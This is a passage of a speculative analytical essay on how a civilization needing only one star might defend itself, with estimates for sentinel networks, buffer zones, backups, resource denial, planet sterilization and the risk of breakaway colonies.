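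A rival could also capture a sentinel and use it to falsely report that all was well. Capturing an armed one would give the rival a weapon too. The home civilization could have neighbouring sentinels check on each other, but it couldn't treat every sudden silence as an attack. In a network of a thousand sentinels that last a thousand years on average, about one would fail every year for ordinary reasons.

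### Policing and quiet expansion

A policing network would aim to stop rivals before they became strong, so its sentinels would have to find newcomers quickly. If a newcomer's industry grew as slowly at first as in Armstrong and Sandberg's Mercury example, a sentinel might need only a small force during the first two decades or so. After that it would need an industry of its own to match the newcomer's. It would also have to search a whole planetary system for a replicator that might weigh 30 grams, and humanity has not yet ruled out much larger probes in the Solar System.

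Some writers on aliens think a civilization might police space on a huge scale without attracting attention. In their alternative to the grabby aliens model, "quiet expansionist" civilizations spread widely but leave most systems almost untouched. Life can evolve there, but the expansionists prevent any new species from becoming a rival. They might stay quiet to hide from enemies or to learn from younger civilizations. A thin presence might also make it easier to coordinate across many stars and avoid internal conflict and value drift.

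The argument about drift has some force, because fewer machines mean fewer chances for something to go wrong. If each sentinel had a one-in-a-million chance of turning against its makers every thousand years, a network of a thousand would produce one rogue every million years on average. A network with only one sentinel at each of the galaxy's 100 billion stars would be thinly spread, but it would still produce about 100,000 rogues every thousand years.

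One objection to the model is that a single defiant group could abandon the policy and start expanding visibly. The model's defenders reply that a much larger loyal force could chase the group down. But the loyal force would have to be close enough to catch the rebels before they built up their own forces, so the civilization would need considerable strength in many places, and its presence would no longer be thin.

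They also argue that we should expect to live in a universe with many quiet expansionists, because grabby aliens would leave less room for species like ours to evolve. This argument relies on the same disputed reasoning about our own existence as the estimates of how full the universe is, and it doesn't show that thin networks can stay loyal.

A civilization could send out sentinels that only watch and still want just one star. If it policed the ten nearest systems, deciding who could live in them and using force against anyone who disagreed, it would in practice be expanding its territory, even if it sent no settlers and used hardly any resources. It would have to keep policing for as long as it feared that someone might arrive.

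## Buffer zones around a home star

A sentinel can watch a star or shoot at what approaches it, but it gives the civilization nowhere to live and little industry to fight with. To gain living space and more industry, the civilization would have to hold other systems, with factories and perhaps settlers in each. The work required depends on how many systems there are to hold.

### Counting the stars

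Golovin, Reffert and colleagues (2022), in *The Fifth Catalogue of Nearby Stars (CNS5)*, count 116 stars within 21 light years of the Sun, 319 within 33 and 1,066 within 49. The average density in their catalogue works out at about 0.0023 stars per cubic light year. A list they cite has 339 systems within 33 light years, including those that contain only brown dwarfs (bodies too light to shine by burning ordinary hydrogen), so the same density will do for systems. A sphere with a radius of r light years then holds about

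N = (4/3)π × 0.0023 × r³ ≈ 0.0096 r³

| Radius (light years) | Systems inside | Area of the border (square light years) | Warning of a ship at 10% of light speed | Time for an order and a reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1,300 | 90 years | 20 years |
| 20 | 77 | 5,000 | 180 years | 40 years |
| 50 | 1,200 | 31,000 | 450 years | 100 years |
| 100 | 9,600 | 126,000 | 900 years | 200 years |

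Doubling the radius of a buffer zone doubles the warning time, but it gives the civilization four times as much border to guard and eight times as many systems to manage.

A civilization could save effort by holding only a thin shell between 45 and 50 light years from home, which contains about 330 systems instead of the 1,200 in the full sphere. But that would leave some 880 systems unattended inside the shell, where a faction from home or a rebellious outpost could settle without crossing the border.

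### Keeping attackers out of nearby systems

The best reason to hold nearby systems is probably to stop a rival from using them as staging posts. Wiblin calls such posts ideal for an attacker, because probes inside the defender's territory could strike with much less delay. A rival firing lasers from Proxima would be aiming with information 8.4 years old by the time the beam arrived, compared with 40 years old from 20 light years away. With the longer delay, a habitat that had changed course could be almost five times as far from its predicted position, so the attacker would have to cover about 23 times the area to be sure of hitting it.

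The extra distance doesn't protect people who still live on planets. A buffer zone is more useful against rivals who first need somewhere to build, such as a faction that leaves home with a single probe.

A rival with fusion reactors could also settle around a brown dwarf, so a buffer zone would need to cover these bodies as well as stars, even though they give almost no light. *The Initial Mass Function Based on the Full-sky 20-pc Census* (Kirkpatrick, Marocco and colleagues, 2023) lists about 3,600 stars and brown dwarfs within 65 light years, counting each member of a multiple system separately. Golovin and colleagues list 2,590 stars in the same volume, and they estimate that astronomers have yet to find about a third of the brown dwarfs within 82 light years. A civilization that could hold other star systems would have better maps than ours.

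### Bases for interception

An army has to cross a buffer state to reach the country behind it, but a ship can cross a buffer zone in space by flying between the held systems. If the zone has a radius of 10 light years, half of all straight routes to the home star stay more than about 3.1 light years from any other held system. With a radius of 50 light years and 1,200 held systems, that distance is still 1.4 light years, and an attacker with a good map could choose one of the emptier routes.

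Suppose a base lies 3.1 light years to the side of the midpoint of a 10-light-year route from the border to the home star. A projectile crosses the border at 90% of the speed of light. By the time the base sees it cross, the projectile has covered more than half the route and will hit home in about five years. A laser beam from the base would need almost nine years to catch it, which is too late to stop it.

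The base could send interceptors to meet a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, since it would notice the ship about six years after the crossing, with 94 years left. The home system could also deal with such a ship itself, so outlying bases are most useful if the civilization wants to fight slow ships far from home, perhaps because those ships carry smaller projectiles to release on the way.

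### Industry and retaliation

In a long war, a civilization with industry in several star systems could replace what it lost in one of them. An article in the magazine Nautilus distinguishes attrition, the gradual destruction of an enemy's forces, from exhaustion, which wears down its industry and public will. It suggests that one side in a space war might give up without being strictly defeated. Extra industry should help with attrition but does less to sustain public will, which may be the weaker point of a civilization that was content before the war and wants nothing from winning it.

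Help from other systems would also be slow. News of an attack would take 10 years to reach a system 10 light years away, and a ship at a tenth of the speed of light would take another 100 years to bring supplies. If even a small factory survived at home and grew as fast as in Armstrong and Sandberg's Mercury example, it would rebuild the home industry long before the supplies arrived. Industry elsewhere would help only if recovery at home took more than a century, or if nothing at home survived.

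A battery around the next star could still be used for revenge. Wiblin recommends a hidden second-strike capability, meaning weapons that survive a surprise attack and can hit back, because the prospect of retaliation discourages attacks. This would deter a rival that knew about the weapons and had something to lose, unless the survivors couldn't discover its location. The civilization could also hide such weapons on unpredictable orbits in its own system, where they would alarm the neighbours less than a battery around the next star.

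### Backups

If an attack destroyed the home system, people or machines elsewhere could carry on. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, work out how much protection this gives. If the civilization has n sites, each with probability p of being lost in a given period, and the losses are independent, then the probability of losing them all is

pⁿ

If each site has a 1% risk of being lost in any thousand-year period, a civilization with two sites has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing both in the same period, and one with three sites has a 1 in a million chance of losing all three.

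No fixed number of sites is enough to last forever, because in every period there is a small risk of losing them all. But Sandberg and Armstrong show that the number only has to grow with the logarithm of time, as long as the civilization replaces lost sites quickly. Suppose it starts with two sites and adds one each time its age, counted in thousand-year periods, grows tenfold. The risk of losing every site is 9 in 10,000 over the first nine periods. The next 90 periods add a tenth of that, the next 900 a hundredth, and so on, so the total risk over all time is 1 in 1,000. After a billion years the civilization would have only eight sites.

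This is a good argument for holding a few systems but a very poor one for holding hundreds. Even a few may be unnecessary. Sandberg and Armstrong also consider a risk that declines with time. If it falls faster than in proportion to 1/t, where t is elapsed time, the total risk over all time is finite, and a single site has some chance of lasting forever without copies. A civilization that kept improving its defences at home might achieve this.

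Wiblin thinks humanity could almost certainly put distributed backups into random orbits around the Sun within 1,000 years. These would protect humanity if something destroyed Earth. A backup at another star adds protection only against disasters that reach every part of the home system.

The value of a backup also depends on what the civilization wants to preserve. A backup saves most of what it values if it cares about its traditions or about there being people at all, but does almost nothing for the ten billion people around the home star, since they die anyway.

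### When the backups fail together

The formula pⁿ depends entirely on independence, and Sandberg and Armstrong expect the main danger in practice to be risks that affect every copy alike. Three such causes seem especially likely here:

- A message or a movement that persuades one settlement to destroy itself or to obey a rival can reach the others too.
- Settlements built from the same plans share the same flaws. A fault that appears after 10,000 years could disable all of them at about the same time.
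- One enemy may attack every site. A rival that has found and destroyed the home system has every reason to look for survivors, and their industry gives off heat.

The table uses the same 1% risk per site. The third column adds an invented 1 in 1,000 chance that something destroys every site at once. In the last column, that chance rises by 1 in 10,000 with every site after the first, because more sites are easier to notice and give a dangerous idea or machine more places to start.

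| Sites | Independent losses only | With a shared cause | With a shared cause that grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.12% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| 10 | practically zero | 0.10% | 0.19% |
| 100 | practically zero | 0.10% | 1.1% |

If a single cause could destroy every site, the second site provides nearly all the benefit of having backups. If the risk from that cause grows with the number of sites, ten sites are less safe than two, and 100 are hardly safer than one. Sandberg and Armstrong mention a similar possibility, that a large collection of backups could become a tempting target for terrorists.

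Partial overlap does less harm. If half of the sites always share the same fate and the rest are independent, six sites are as safe as four independent ones, so the civilization can make up for the overlap with two extra sites.

The civilization could also make its sites less alike by giving them different machines, separate governments and little contact. That would protect them from shared flaws and dangerous messages. But a settlement this independent might soon develop its own goals and become a neighbour, possibly a rival. The more independent a backup is, the less certain the civilization can be that it preserves what it was meant to preserve.

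Sandberg and Armstrong point out that replacing lost sites can go wrong because the system for detecting lost copies can fail. If a colony's transmitter broke down, the home civilization might send replacements, who would arrive a century later to find the colony alive and perhaps unwilling to share. Sandberg and Armstrong propose using several independent systems to manage the copies, though these systems would also need maintenance.

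### How wide the zone should be

If keeping rivals at a distance reduces the outside risk, and every held system adds some inside risk, there is a best radius. All the risk figures in the following calculation are assumptions. The outside risk is 50 in a million without a buffer zone and halves with every 10 light years of radius. Each held system adds 0.1 in a million, for instance because it might revolt. The total, in millionths, is

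R(r) = 50 × 2^(−r/10) + 0.1 × 0.0096 r³

At radius r, widening the zone by one more light year brings in about 0.029r² systems. Their inside risk equals the outside risk they remove when

0.0029 r² = 3.47 × 2^(−r/10)

The solution is about 18 light years, which means holding a little under 60 systems.

| Radius (light years) | Outside risk (in a million) | Inside risk (in a million) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
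| 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 10 | 25 | 1 | 26 |
| 18 | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| 30 | 6 | 26 | 32 |
| 36 | 4 | 45 | 49 |
| 50 | 2 | 120 | 122 |

A zone with a radius of 36 light years, twice the best radius, would be about as dangerous as no zone. At 50 light years, the total risk would be more than double the risk with no zone, although outsiders would pose very little threat.

The best radius doesn't change much with the assumptions. It would be 8 light years if each system were ten times as risky and 34 light years if each were ten times safer, but the number of systems inside it would rise from about 5 to about 375. A planner who misjudged this risk by a factor of ten might therefore pick a radius that looks sensible and end up with many times too many colonies.

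The assumption that outside risk halves every 10 light years is generous to buffer zones. A buffer zone barely reduces the danger from lasers fired at planets or from projectiles that fly between the held stars. If only a fifth of the outside risk came from rivals who needed a nearby base, the best radius would be about 11 light years, and holding the 12 systems inside it would cut the total risk only from 50 to 46 in a million. Better defences at home would probably reduce the risk more.

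### The stars don't stay in the zone

In *Stellar encounters in the solar neighbourhood*, Fernandez-Puig, Morales and colleagues (2026) calculated that each star comes within a parsec (3.26 light years) of another system about 10.6 times per million years, give or take 4.5. The median relative speed in these encounters is about 61 kilometres per second, so the distance between two systems can change by a light year in about 5,000 years.

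Roughly r² star systems enter a buffer zone with a radius of r light years every million years, and about as many leave. A zone with a radius of 10 light years gains a new system about every 10,000 years and replaces all its systems in about 100,000 years. At 20 light years, a new system arrives about every 2,500 years, and full replacement takes about 190,000 years.

The star nearest the Sun changes over time. Proxima will be at its closest in about 26,600 years, 3.2 light years away. About 36,000 years from now, the star Ross 248 will pass at 3.0 light years and be nearer than Proxima.

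A civilization with a permanent buffer zone would therefore have to keep claiming new systems just to stay the same size. Astronomers could predict each arrival long in advance, but every new claim risks a fault or a revolt. If the 0.1 in a million chance applies to each claim and the zone has to last a million years, the best radius falls from 18 to between 8 and 9 light years. The civilization would hold only about six systems at a time, but it would have to claim more than 70 others over the period.

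An arriving star might also be inhabited. Fernandez-Puig and colleagues speculate about "star-hopping", in which a civilization waits for another star to pass close by, then settles there, and so spreads through the galaxy using very little energy. A rival could enter a buffer zone this way without braking or firing an engine. The star GJ 710 will pass about 0.2 light years from the Sun in 1.3 million years, although an average star has an encounter this close only about once every 48 million years.

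Systems that leave the buffer zone are a bigger problem. At 61 kilometres per second, a settled system would be 200 light years away after a million years, along with its settlers and factories. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019) models settlement among moving stars, with every settled system sending probes to suitable stars that come within range. In the model, settlement spreads even when ships can travel only short distances, because the stars carry it along. Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues estimate that it would cross the galaxy within 300 million years, assuming the fastest stars move at about 100 kilometres per second.

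If a zone of 20 light years sent off 400 settled systems every million years, a few of the departing colonies would probably want to settle other stars, and the contented civilization would have accidentally founded an expansionist one. To prevent this, it could evacuate each system before it drifted over the border, which would displace a whole population about every 2,500 years. Or it could run the zone entirely with machines and shut them down as they left, but the machines would have to obey the shutdown order even if they had been running on their own for 100,000 years.

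## Denying resources to future rivals

A buffer zone protects a civilization only while the settlers or machines that hold it stay loyal. Resource denial may need fewer of them, because a rival has little reason to stop at a system it can't use. A civilization could try any of these methods:

- A token claim is a beacon or small probe that announces that the system is taken.
- Thin occupation puts policing sentinels in a system and leaves the rest untouched.
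- Using up accessible material means removing the planets, moons and asteroids that a rival would build from.
- Sterilization destroys a planet's capacity for life, so that no rival evolves there.

### The energy needed to remove planets and stars

Taking a planet apart requires at least its gravitational binding energy, which for a planet of uniform density is

U = (3/5) × GM² / R

where M is the planet's mass, R its radius and G the gravitational constant. For Earth, U is about 2.2 × 10³² joules, which the Sun emits in just under a week. *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* (2015) gives the same order of magnitude and notes that a collision between two planet-sized bodies can release enough energy to destroy one of them. A patient civilization might therefore get much of the energy from the planets' own motion.

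To keep a planet's material from rivals, a civilization would have to throw it out of the system or drop it into the star. Only taking the planet apart would make the material easier to mine, because a rival would no longer have to lift it out of a deep gravity well. Throwing an Earth-mass planet out of Earth's orbit and away from the Sun would take at least 2.7 × 10³³ joules, or 80 days of the Sun's output, and the planet could be thrown out whole. Doing the same from the orbit of Proxima b would take about 350 years of Proxima's output, because the star is so dim.

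Stars are much harder to remove. *Lazarus Stars* (Scoggins and Kipping, 2022) estimates that lifting gas off a star takes about GM/R of energy per kilogram, where M and R are now the star's mass and radius. For the Sun this is 1.9 × 10¹¹ joules per kilogram, so lifting all of its 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms would take about 3.8 × 10⁴¹ joules, as much energy as the Sun emits in 31 million years.

Even that is optimistic. Scoggins and Kipping also cite an estimate for another method that needs a hundred times as much energy per kilogram, which would bring the total to about three billion years of output. A star also dims as it loses mass, so machines that ran on sunlight would work more and more slowly. At half its present mass, the Sun would give only a few per cent of its present light. Removing Proxima would use about two billion years of its own output. The machines are also unlikely to last. According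 to *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026), a swarm of solar collectors needs constant steering to prevent a chain reaction of collisions, which may make a large enough swarm impossible to maintain for long periods.

Even if a civilization removed a star's hydrogen, the gas would still be drifting nearby, and a rival with fusion reactors could use it. Scoggins and Kipping instead considered removing mass from a star to extend its life. Lifting about a fiftieth of the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres from the Sun each year would offset its gradual brightening and add up to 10 billion years to its life, using as little as 0.03% of its output. A civilization that needs only one star could use this method to delay having to move to another.

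### How much a rival can do with leftovers

A civilization can't remove a star in any reasonable time, so to deny the star to a rival it has to deprive the rival of the material for collecting the star's light. If solar collectors weighed one kilogram per square metre and orbited a star like the Sun at Mercury's distance, catching all the light would take about 4 × 10²² kilograms of material, a little over half the mass of the Moon. Catching a millionth of it would take the material of one asteroid about 30 kilometres across and would supply 20 million times as much power as humanity used in 2022.

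Removing material from a star system could stop a rival from building a huge industry there, but probably not from using the system as a stepping stone. Even if a civilization cleared out the planets, a single large asteroid would leave a rival enough material to launch probes to other stars. The Solar System has hundreds of asteroids that size, and perhaps a trillion comets far beyond the planets.

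Killing the life on a planet takes far less energy than moving the planet. Boiling away Earth's oceans would take about 4 × 10²⁷ joules, which the Sun emits in ten seconds, although microbes deep underground might survive. The table compares the methods and gives the energy for each as the time the Sun would take to emit it at its present output.

| Method | Energy | Can the civilization undo it? | Visibility | Rivals it stops |
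|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token claim | A microsecond | Yes, at any time | High, on purpose | Those that respect claims |
| Thin occupation | A microsecond to arrive, then local energy | Yes, while the machines obey | Waste heat, mainly noticeable from nearby | Small groups that arrive with little |
| Removing an Earth-mass planet | 80 days | No | High during the work | Those that need a large industry there |
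| Sterilizing an Earth-like planet | 10 seconds | No, perhaps for billions of years | Easy to mistake for a natural disaster | Only life from that planet |
| Removing a Sun-like star | At least 31 million years | No | High for millions of years | Almost none, since the hydrogen remains |

A rival can ignore a token claim. An essay on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium estimates that a probe could eventually harvest 10²⁵ or more times the energy of its trip at its destination, and few expanders would give that up because of a beacon.

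### How firms keep competitors out

Firms sometimes open shops or hold patents they don't need so that competitors can't have them, much as European governments annexed parts of Africa partly to keep one another out. Economists have worked out when this is profitable for firms.

Eaton and Lipsey (1979), in *The theory of market pre-emption*, studied a growing market spread over an area. As a town with one shop grows, a second shop will eventually be able to break even, and a competitor would open one then. The owner of the first shop can see this coming, so he keeps his monopoly by opening a second shop slightly earlier and holding excess capacity until there are enough customers to fill it.

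The owner outbids the competitor because it has more to lose. Suppose that it earns 100 a year alone, and that two competing firms would earn 35 each. The competitor would pay up to 35 a year for the second site, but the owner would pay up to 65 to keep its profit from falling to 35. In general, the established firm pays more whenever

monopoly profit − its profit after entry > the newcomer's profit

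In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery applied similar reasoning to patents. A monopolist might buy or develop a patent it never intends to use, because the monopoly would end if a competitor held it. Stephen Salant's *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* summarises their thesis that even a monopolist that is bad at research has an incentive to outspend more efficient rivals. Research has a predictable result in their model, and *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out that the smallest lead then keeps everyone else out.

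The result can reverse if nobody knows who will make the discovery first. A monopolist then invests less than a challenger because it keeps earning its existing profits while it waits. A contented civilization is in a similar position while the neighbouring system stays empty, so it has little reason to hurry.

Preemption can also waste much of the value it is meant to protect. Bollinger, Doraszelski and colleagues (2024), in *The timing and location of entry in growing markets*, modelled firms that choose when and where to open, and found that firms open too early for fear of being second, which wastes part of their profits. Their data on petrol stations, restaurants and hotels in isolated markets fit the model. Two civilizations that each need only one star system could likewise rush to claim another star that neither wants, because each fears the other will take it first.

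Compass Lexecon's *Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion* (2026) describes a study of American drive-in cinemas from 1945 to 1957, in which mid-sized markets were where owners were most likely to open early to block competitors. Small markets have little room for a competitor anyway, and large ones are too big for one owner to fill. By the same reasoning, a civilization might hope to fill the ten or so star systems within 10 light years, but not the galaxy.

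### Whether a rival would believe the claim

The comparison with firms doesn't hold for what each side could gain or lose. A rival that takes a neighbouring system gains a whole star, while a contented civilization may lose only a little safety, perhaps a one in a million added chance of losing its home. The civilization can easily commit more resources than the rival, but it shouldn't accept more than a one in a million risk of losing its home to keep the rival out. An expander with unbounded values might accept a much larger risk to take the system.

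Judd (1985), in *Credible Spatial Preemption*, showed why this matters. Earlier models assumed that an established firm would keep all its shops after a competitor arrived, and Judd let it close some. The game has four steps:

1. The established firm opens its shops.
2. The competitor sees them and decides whether to open one.
3. The established firm can close any of its shops.
4. Everyone sets prices.

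Suppose a company owns a café at each end of a town, and a competitor opens next door to the eastern one. The two neighbours cut prices until neither makes a profit. Their cheap coffee also draws customers from the western café, whose profit falls from 10 to 4. If the company closes its eastern café, the competitor can raise its prices and the western café earns 7, so the company is better off leaving. A competitor that works this out beforehand will open, so the eastern café does not deter it. Judd found that a monopoly is harder to keep when the goods are close substitutes, leaving is cheap and competition is intense.

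A civilization that needs only one star system would often give up a neighboring system rather than fight for it. Suppose holding that system reduces its outside risk by one in a million, while fighting a newcomer there creates a one in 10,000 chance that the war reaches home. Fighting would then add a hundred times as much risk as holding the system removes. If the rival expects the civilization to leave, the claim will not deter it.

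Murooka's *Credible Spatial Preemption Revisited in Entry-Exit Game* (2010) describes an exception. In the model, customers live around a circle of length 1 and pay a travel cost of t per unit of distance. The established firm opens five evenly spaced shops. If it later cut back to one shop, it would earn at most 0.25t, but it can earn at least 0.284t with two well-placed shops, so it keeps at least two. The competitor can then earn no more than 0.218t, compared with up to 0.25t against a single shop. If opening a shop costs between 0.218t and 0.25t, the competitor stays away.

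An established firm can keep out a competitor by opening extra shops under two conditions, neither of which holds between the stars. First, the shops must still make money, so that the firm has a reason to stay. A contented civilization gets nothing from its extra systems except safety. Second, opening a shop must cost at least 87% of the most that the competitor could earn against a single shop. A probe's trip takes perhaps 10⁻²⁵ of the energy that it could eventually collect.

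The civilization would therefore have to make leaving impossible, or at least very unattractive. Murooka cites earlier work by Gillian Hadfield showing that a firm can do this by franchising, presumably because the owner of a single shop has no other shops to protect by closing it. The interstellar equivalent would be settlers with nowhere else to go. They would defend their system for their own reasons, and might one day defend it against the civilization that sent them. Machines ordered never to retreat could also hold a system, but they might start a war that the people at home wanted to avoid.

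Destroying a planet avoids this difficulty because it cannot be undone. The more reversible a method is, the less reason a rival has to believe it will last. Weak rivals are an exception. Thin occupation might well be credible against a faction from home that arrives with one small probe, for example, because the occupier would risk little by fighting it.

### Sterilization and the berserker hypothesis

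Sterilization targets species that don't exist yet, so the decision differs from a preemptive attack on an existing civilization, which may retaliate.

The idea comes mostly from attempts to explain why nobody has found aliens. The astrophysicist and novelist David Brin reviewed these explanations in *The Great Silence* (1983). He tested each against what astronomers observe and against "non-exclusivity", the assumption that civilizations will differ unless something makes them alike. According to the passage reprinted in Science Frontiers' *The 'great silence'* (1984), only two explanations passed both tests, and Brin found them depressing.

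The berserker hypothesis, which Brin called "Deadly Probes", is named after the life-destroying machines in Fred Saberhagen's novels. It proposes that self-replicating probes spread through the galaxy and destroy civilizations as they appear. Very few species would have to build such probes. The lecture notes on Brin's article, also titled *The 'Great Silence'*, give the example of one paranoid or xenophobic species in 10,000. In *Xenology*, Brin describes a version by the novelist and physicist Gregory Benford in which a species wants to prevent competition from arising anywhere, so its probes wait for new radio signals and then bomb the source.

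In Brin's other surviving explanation, "Ecological Holocaust", settlers need not be hostile. They use up a world's resources, crowd out its larger animals and eventually die or move on. No native species is likely to become intelligent while they are there. If this is right, ordinary settlement would prevent native rivals from emerging as a side effect, unless the settlers left large areas wild.

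Brin estimates that a planet needs about three billion years of evolution before intelligence is feasible. After the dinosaurs died out, however, small mammals took only about 65 million years to produce humans. A civilization that sterilized planets would therefore delay a rival by tens of millions of years if it killed only the large animals, and by billions if it killed everything.

Life on Earth has lasted for billions of years, which is some evidence against sterilizers. Armstrong and Sandberg concluded in 2013 that even slowly spreading berserkers able to destroy civilizations elsewhere would very probably have destroyed humanity by now. But nobody could have made this observation on a sterilized planet, so Earth's survival is weaker evidence about the rest of the galaxy than it seems. Probes that wait for radio signals are harder to rule out, since humanity's signals have travelled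 only a little over a hundred light years.

### Why a contented civilization should leave other life alone

The stars near a civilization's home system will drift away long before simple life on their planets could produce a species that travels between stars. Sterilizing those planets therefore gives the home system no special protection. To protect itself this way, a contented civilization would have to sterilize living planets across most of the galaxy.

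The moral objection to sterilizing a planet is strongest where there are animals that can suffer, because sterilization kills them all. If the planet has only microbes, the objection is that minds might have evolved there. One reply is that preventing this wrongs nobody, since a species that never exists cannot miss anything. Philosophers disagree about whether possible lives matter. But a civilization that treats a future species as a danger needs a reason not to treat its absence as a loss. Brin hoped that some older species had taught others "respect for the hidden potential of life", and he compared the silence of the sky to adults speaking softly in a nursery.

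The argument that a certain loss of microbes is better than a small chance of losing billions of people would be serious if sterilization were the only way to remove the danger, but a civilization may have other options. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) discuss how a civilization that controls a large region could deal with young species inside it. They call preventing such species from emerging the most trivial way, but a civilization could also limit their technology or eventually bring them into its own society. Because evolution is slow, it could watch for millions of years before choosing, though any killing would then involve creatures closer to persons.

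Sterilization also shows others that a civilization is dangerous. Anyone who learned of it would have to wonder whether they were next, and might strike first. The usual reply is that it could be kept secret. According to *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations*, debris from a destroyed planet would last for several centuries but would be unlikely to reveal what had happened. An asteroid impact might explain one dead planet, but hundreds would be harder to explain, especially to an observer who had seen oxygen disappear from their atmospheres.

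The economist Robin Hanson raised further problems in a 1996 mailing-list message, *low profile*. He was writing about probes that destroy new civilizations, but most of his points apply here. A target may be a trap meant to expose its attacker. A probe that slows down to investigate risks capture, and its captors might trace it home. If there are many civilizations, each would prefer that another spend the resources and take the risk. Hanson guessed that the best strategy was to expand as fast as possible, so that a system had launched a billion probes or more before anyone came to destroy it, though he wanted a simulation to check this. An expander might accept losing a system it had already used, but losing its only system would be a disaster for a contented civilization.

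A civilization that uses sterilization could instead want to be feared, in the hope that rivals would keep away. This deterrence would work only if rivals knew who was responsible, so the civilization couldn't also keep its identity secret.

A galaxy-wide programme would also need self-replicating machines designed to destroy life, with an instruction to spare their makers. The kind of copying error that produces predator probes in the model by Chen and colleagues could presumably also delete that instruction. Better copying might prevent this. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* includes the argument that probes which keep their instructions intact avoid a build-up of errors.

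The copying would have to be extremely accurate. If there were one probe at each of the galaxy's 100 billion stars, and each had a one in a trillion chance of someday targeting the home system, the chance that at least one would do so would be almost 10%. That is about 2,000 times the outside risk of 50 in a million assumed in the earlier examples.

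## Colonies that break away

A civilization creates a rival if the people or machines it sends to other stars stop following its wishes. A breakaway colony would begin with a star, working industry and detailed knowledge of the home system's defences. Most might only want to run their own affairs, but the civilization founded them to remove a very small risk, so even a few dangerous ones would leave it worse off.

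### Why a colony stops obeying

An order takes 4.2 years to reach even Proxima Centauri, the nearest star. Kevin Kohler, cited in *A nightwatchman on every probe* by the research organisation Forethought, points out that empires held together with message delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. Forethought adds that it is unclear how quickly an empire's cohesion weakens as the delay grows. Light travels a quarter of a light year in three months, far beyond the planets but far short of any other star. Sivier (2000), in *The Development of Politics in Extraterrestrial Colonies*, similarly argues that an interstellar empire is impossible without faster-than-light travel, but that one within the Solar System might be possible.

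Ćirković (2018), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, is more hopeful, comparing delays of years or decades to those of ancient empires, especially if people come to live much longer. A three-month delay is about 1/300 of a 75-year life. People would have to live about 1,260 years for the delay to Proxima to be the same share of their lives, and 6,000 years for a colony 20 light years away. Longer lives might make everyone more patient, but they wouldn't slow a revolt. Britain's soldiers also travelled as fast as its letters, whereas soldiers sent to Proxima at a tenth of the speed of light would arrive 38 years after a radio message sent when they left.

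The settlers are also unlikely to be typical of the population they leave. If 1% of a contented population is deeply dissatisfied, and these people are 50 times as likely as the others to volunteer, they would make up about a third of the settlers. Machines sent as settlers would also differ from most machines at home, because running a star system without help requires more freedom to make decisions.

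Later generations will differ even more. Torres (2018), in the magazine Nautilus, expects natural selection to change settlers on different planets, and deliberate changes to bodies and brains to matter more. Each settlement would also develop its own languages, religions and governments. Even if each generation passed on 99% of its loyalty to the next, and a generation lasted 30 years, 72% would be left after 1,000 years and under 4% after 10,000.

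Even settlers who kept their ancestors' values would have different interests from the home system. The Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for what they launch, and Alibi's *I Need Some Space, Man* infers that states would have to control a colony's inhabitants however long ago their ancestors left Earth. According to the article, third- or fourth-generation inhabitants of Mars would be unlikely to accept this. The inhabitants of a buffer zone would have a stronger grievance, since they are placed there to be attacked before the home system is. They might prefer to make peace with the rival, or to build a much larger industry than the home government allows. Once they can make everything they need, the home system has little to offer them except information.

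### The odds of keeping every colony

Suppose each colony has a probability p of breaking away in any thousand years, independently of the others. The chance that n colonies all stay loyal for t thousand years is then

(1 − p)ⁿᵗ

If each of 100 colonies has a 1% chance of breaking away within a thousand years, the chance that all of them stay loyal is 37%. If the risk is 0.1% each, the chance is 90%. At a constant rate of breaking away, the odds depend only on the number of colonies multiplied by the time, so 100 colonies over 10,000 years have the same odds as 1,000 colonies over 1,000 years.

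| Colonies × thousands of years | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% | 99.999% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 99% |
| 60,000 | practically zero | practically zero | 55% |

The last row roughly corresponds to holding the 18-light-year buffer zone from the earlier calculation, with about 60 systems, for a million years. For a 90% chance that all of them stay loyal, p would have to be below about two in a million per thousand years, and no human institution has a record that could support such an estimate.

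Colonies might also break away together, for instance because the same message persuades all of them. In the extreme case, where 100 colonies each have a 1% risk of breaking away and always act together, there is a 99% chance that all stay loyal and a 1% chance that the home system faces 100 rebels at once.

A breakaway matters to a contented civilization only if it threatens the home system. Suppose p is 1% and one breakaway colony in a thousand goes on to destroy its founders. Each colony then adds a risk of 10 in a million per thousand years. The earlier estimate from the grabby aliens model puts the chance of meeting an alien expander in the same time at about 0.5 in a million, so a single colony would be twenty times as dangerous as the aliens it was meant to guard against. The two risks would be equal if one breakaway in 20,000 destroyed its founders. Nobody knows the true fraction,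 but it would have to be extremely small for defense against aliens alone to justify founding colonies.

### The case that settlement leads to war

Torres thinks that conflict between settlements would be extremely hard to avoid. The Nautilus article summarises a paper that Torres published in the journal *Futures*, and its argument assumes that no other civilization is able to settle space. It has five steps:

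1. Settlements diverge in body, mind and belief until they can hardly understand one another. Some may doubt that the others are conscious at all.
2. Settlements that don't trust each other take up arms for protection, and each suspects that the other's defences are part of a plan of attack. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, and it can lead to war even if everyone wants peace.
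3. Individuals escape a similar trap by setting up a government with a monopoly on force, which the philosopher Thomas Hobbes called the Leviathan.
4. No government could do this between the stars, because it would always act too late. A ship that left in 2018 for Gliese 581, 20.4 light years away, at a quarter of the speed of light would arrive around 2100, and Earth would hear of it around 2120.
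5. The threat of retaliation can't replace a government. With billions of species about, a victim might not know who had attacked it. Defences have often lagged behind new weapons, and anyone who fears a future attack has a reason to strike first.

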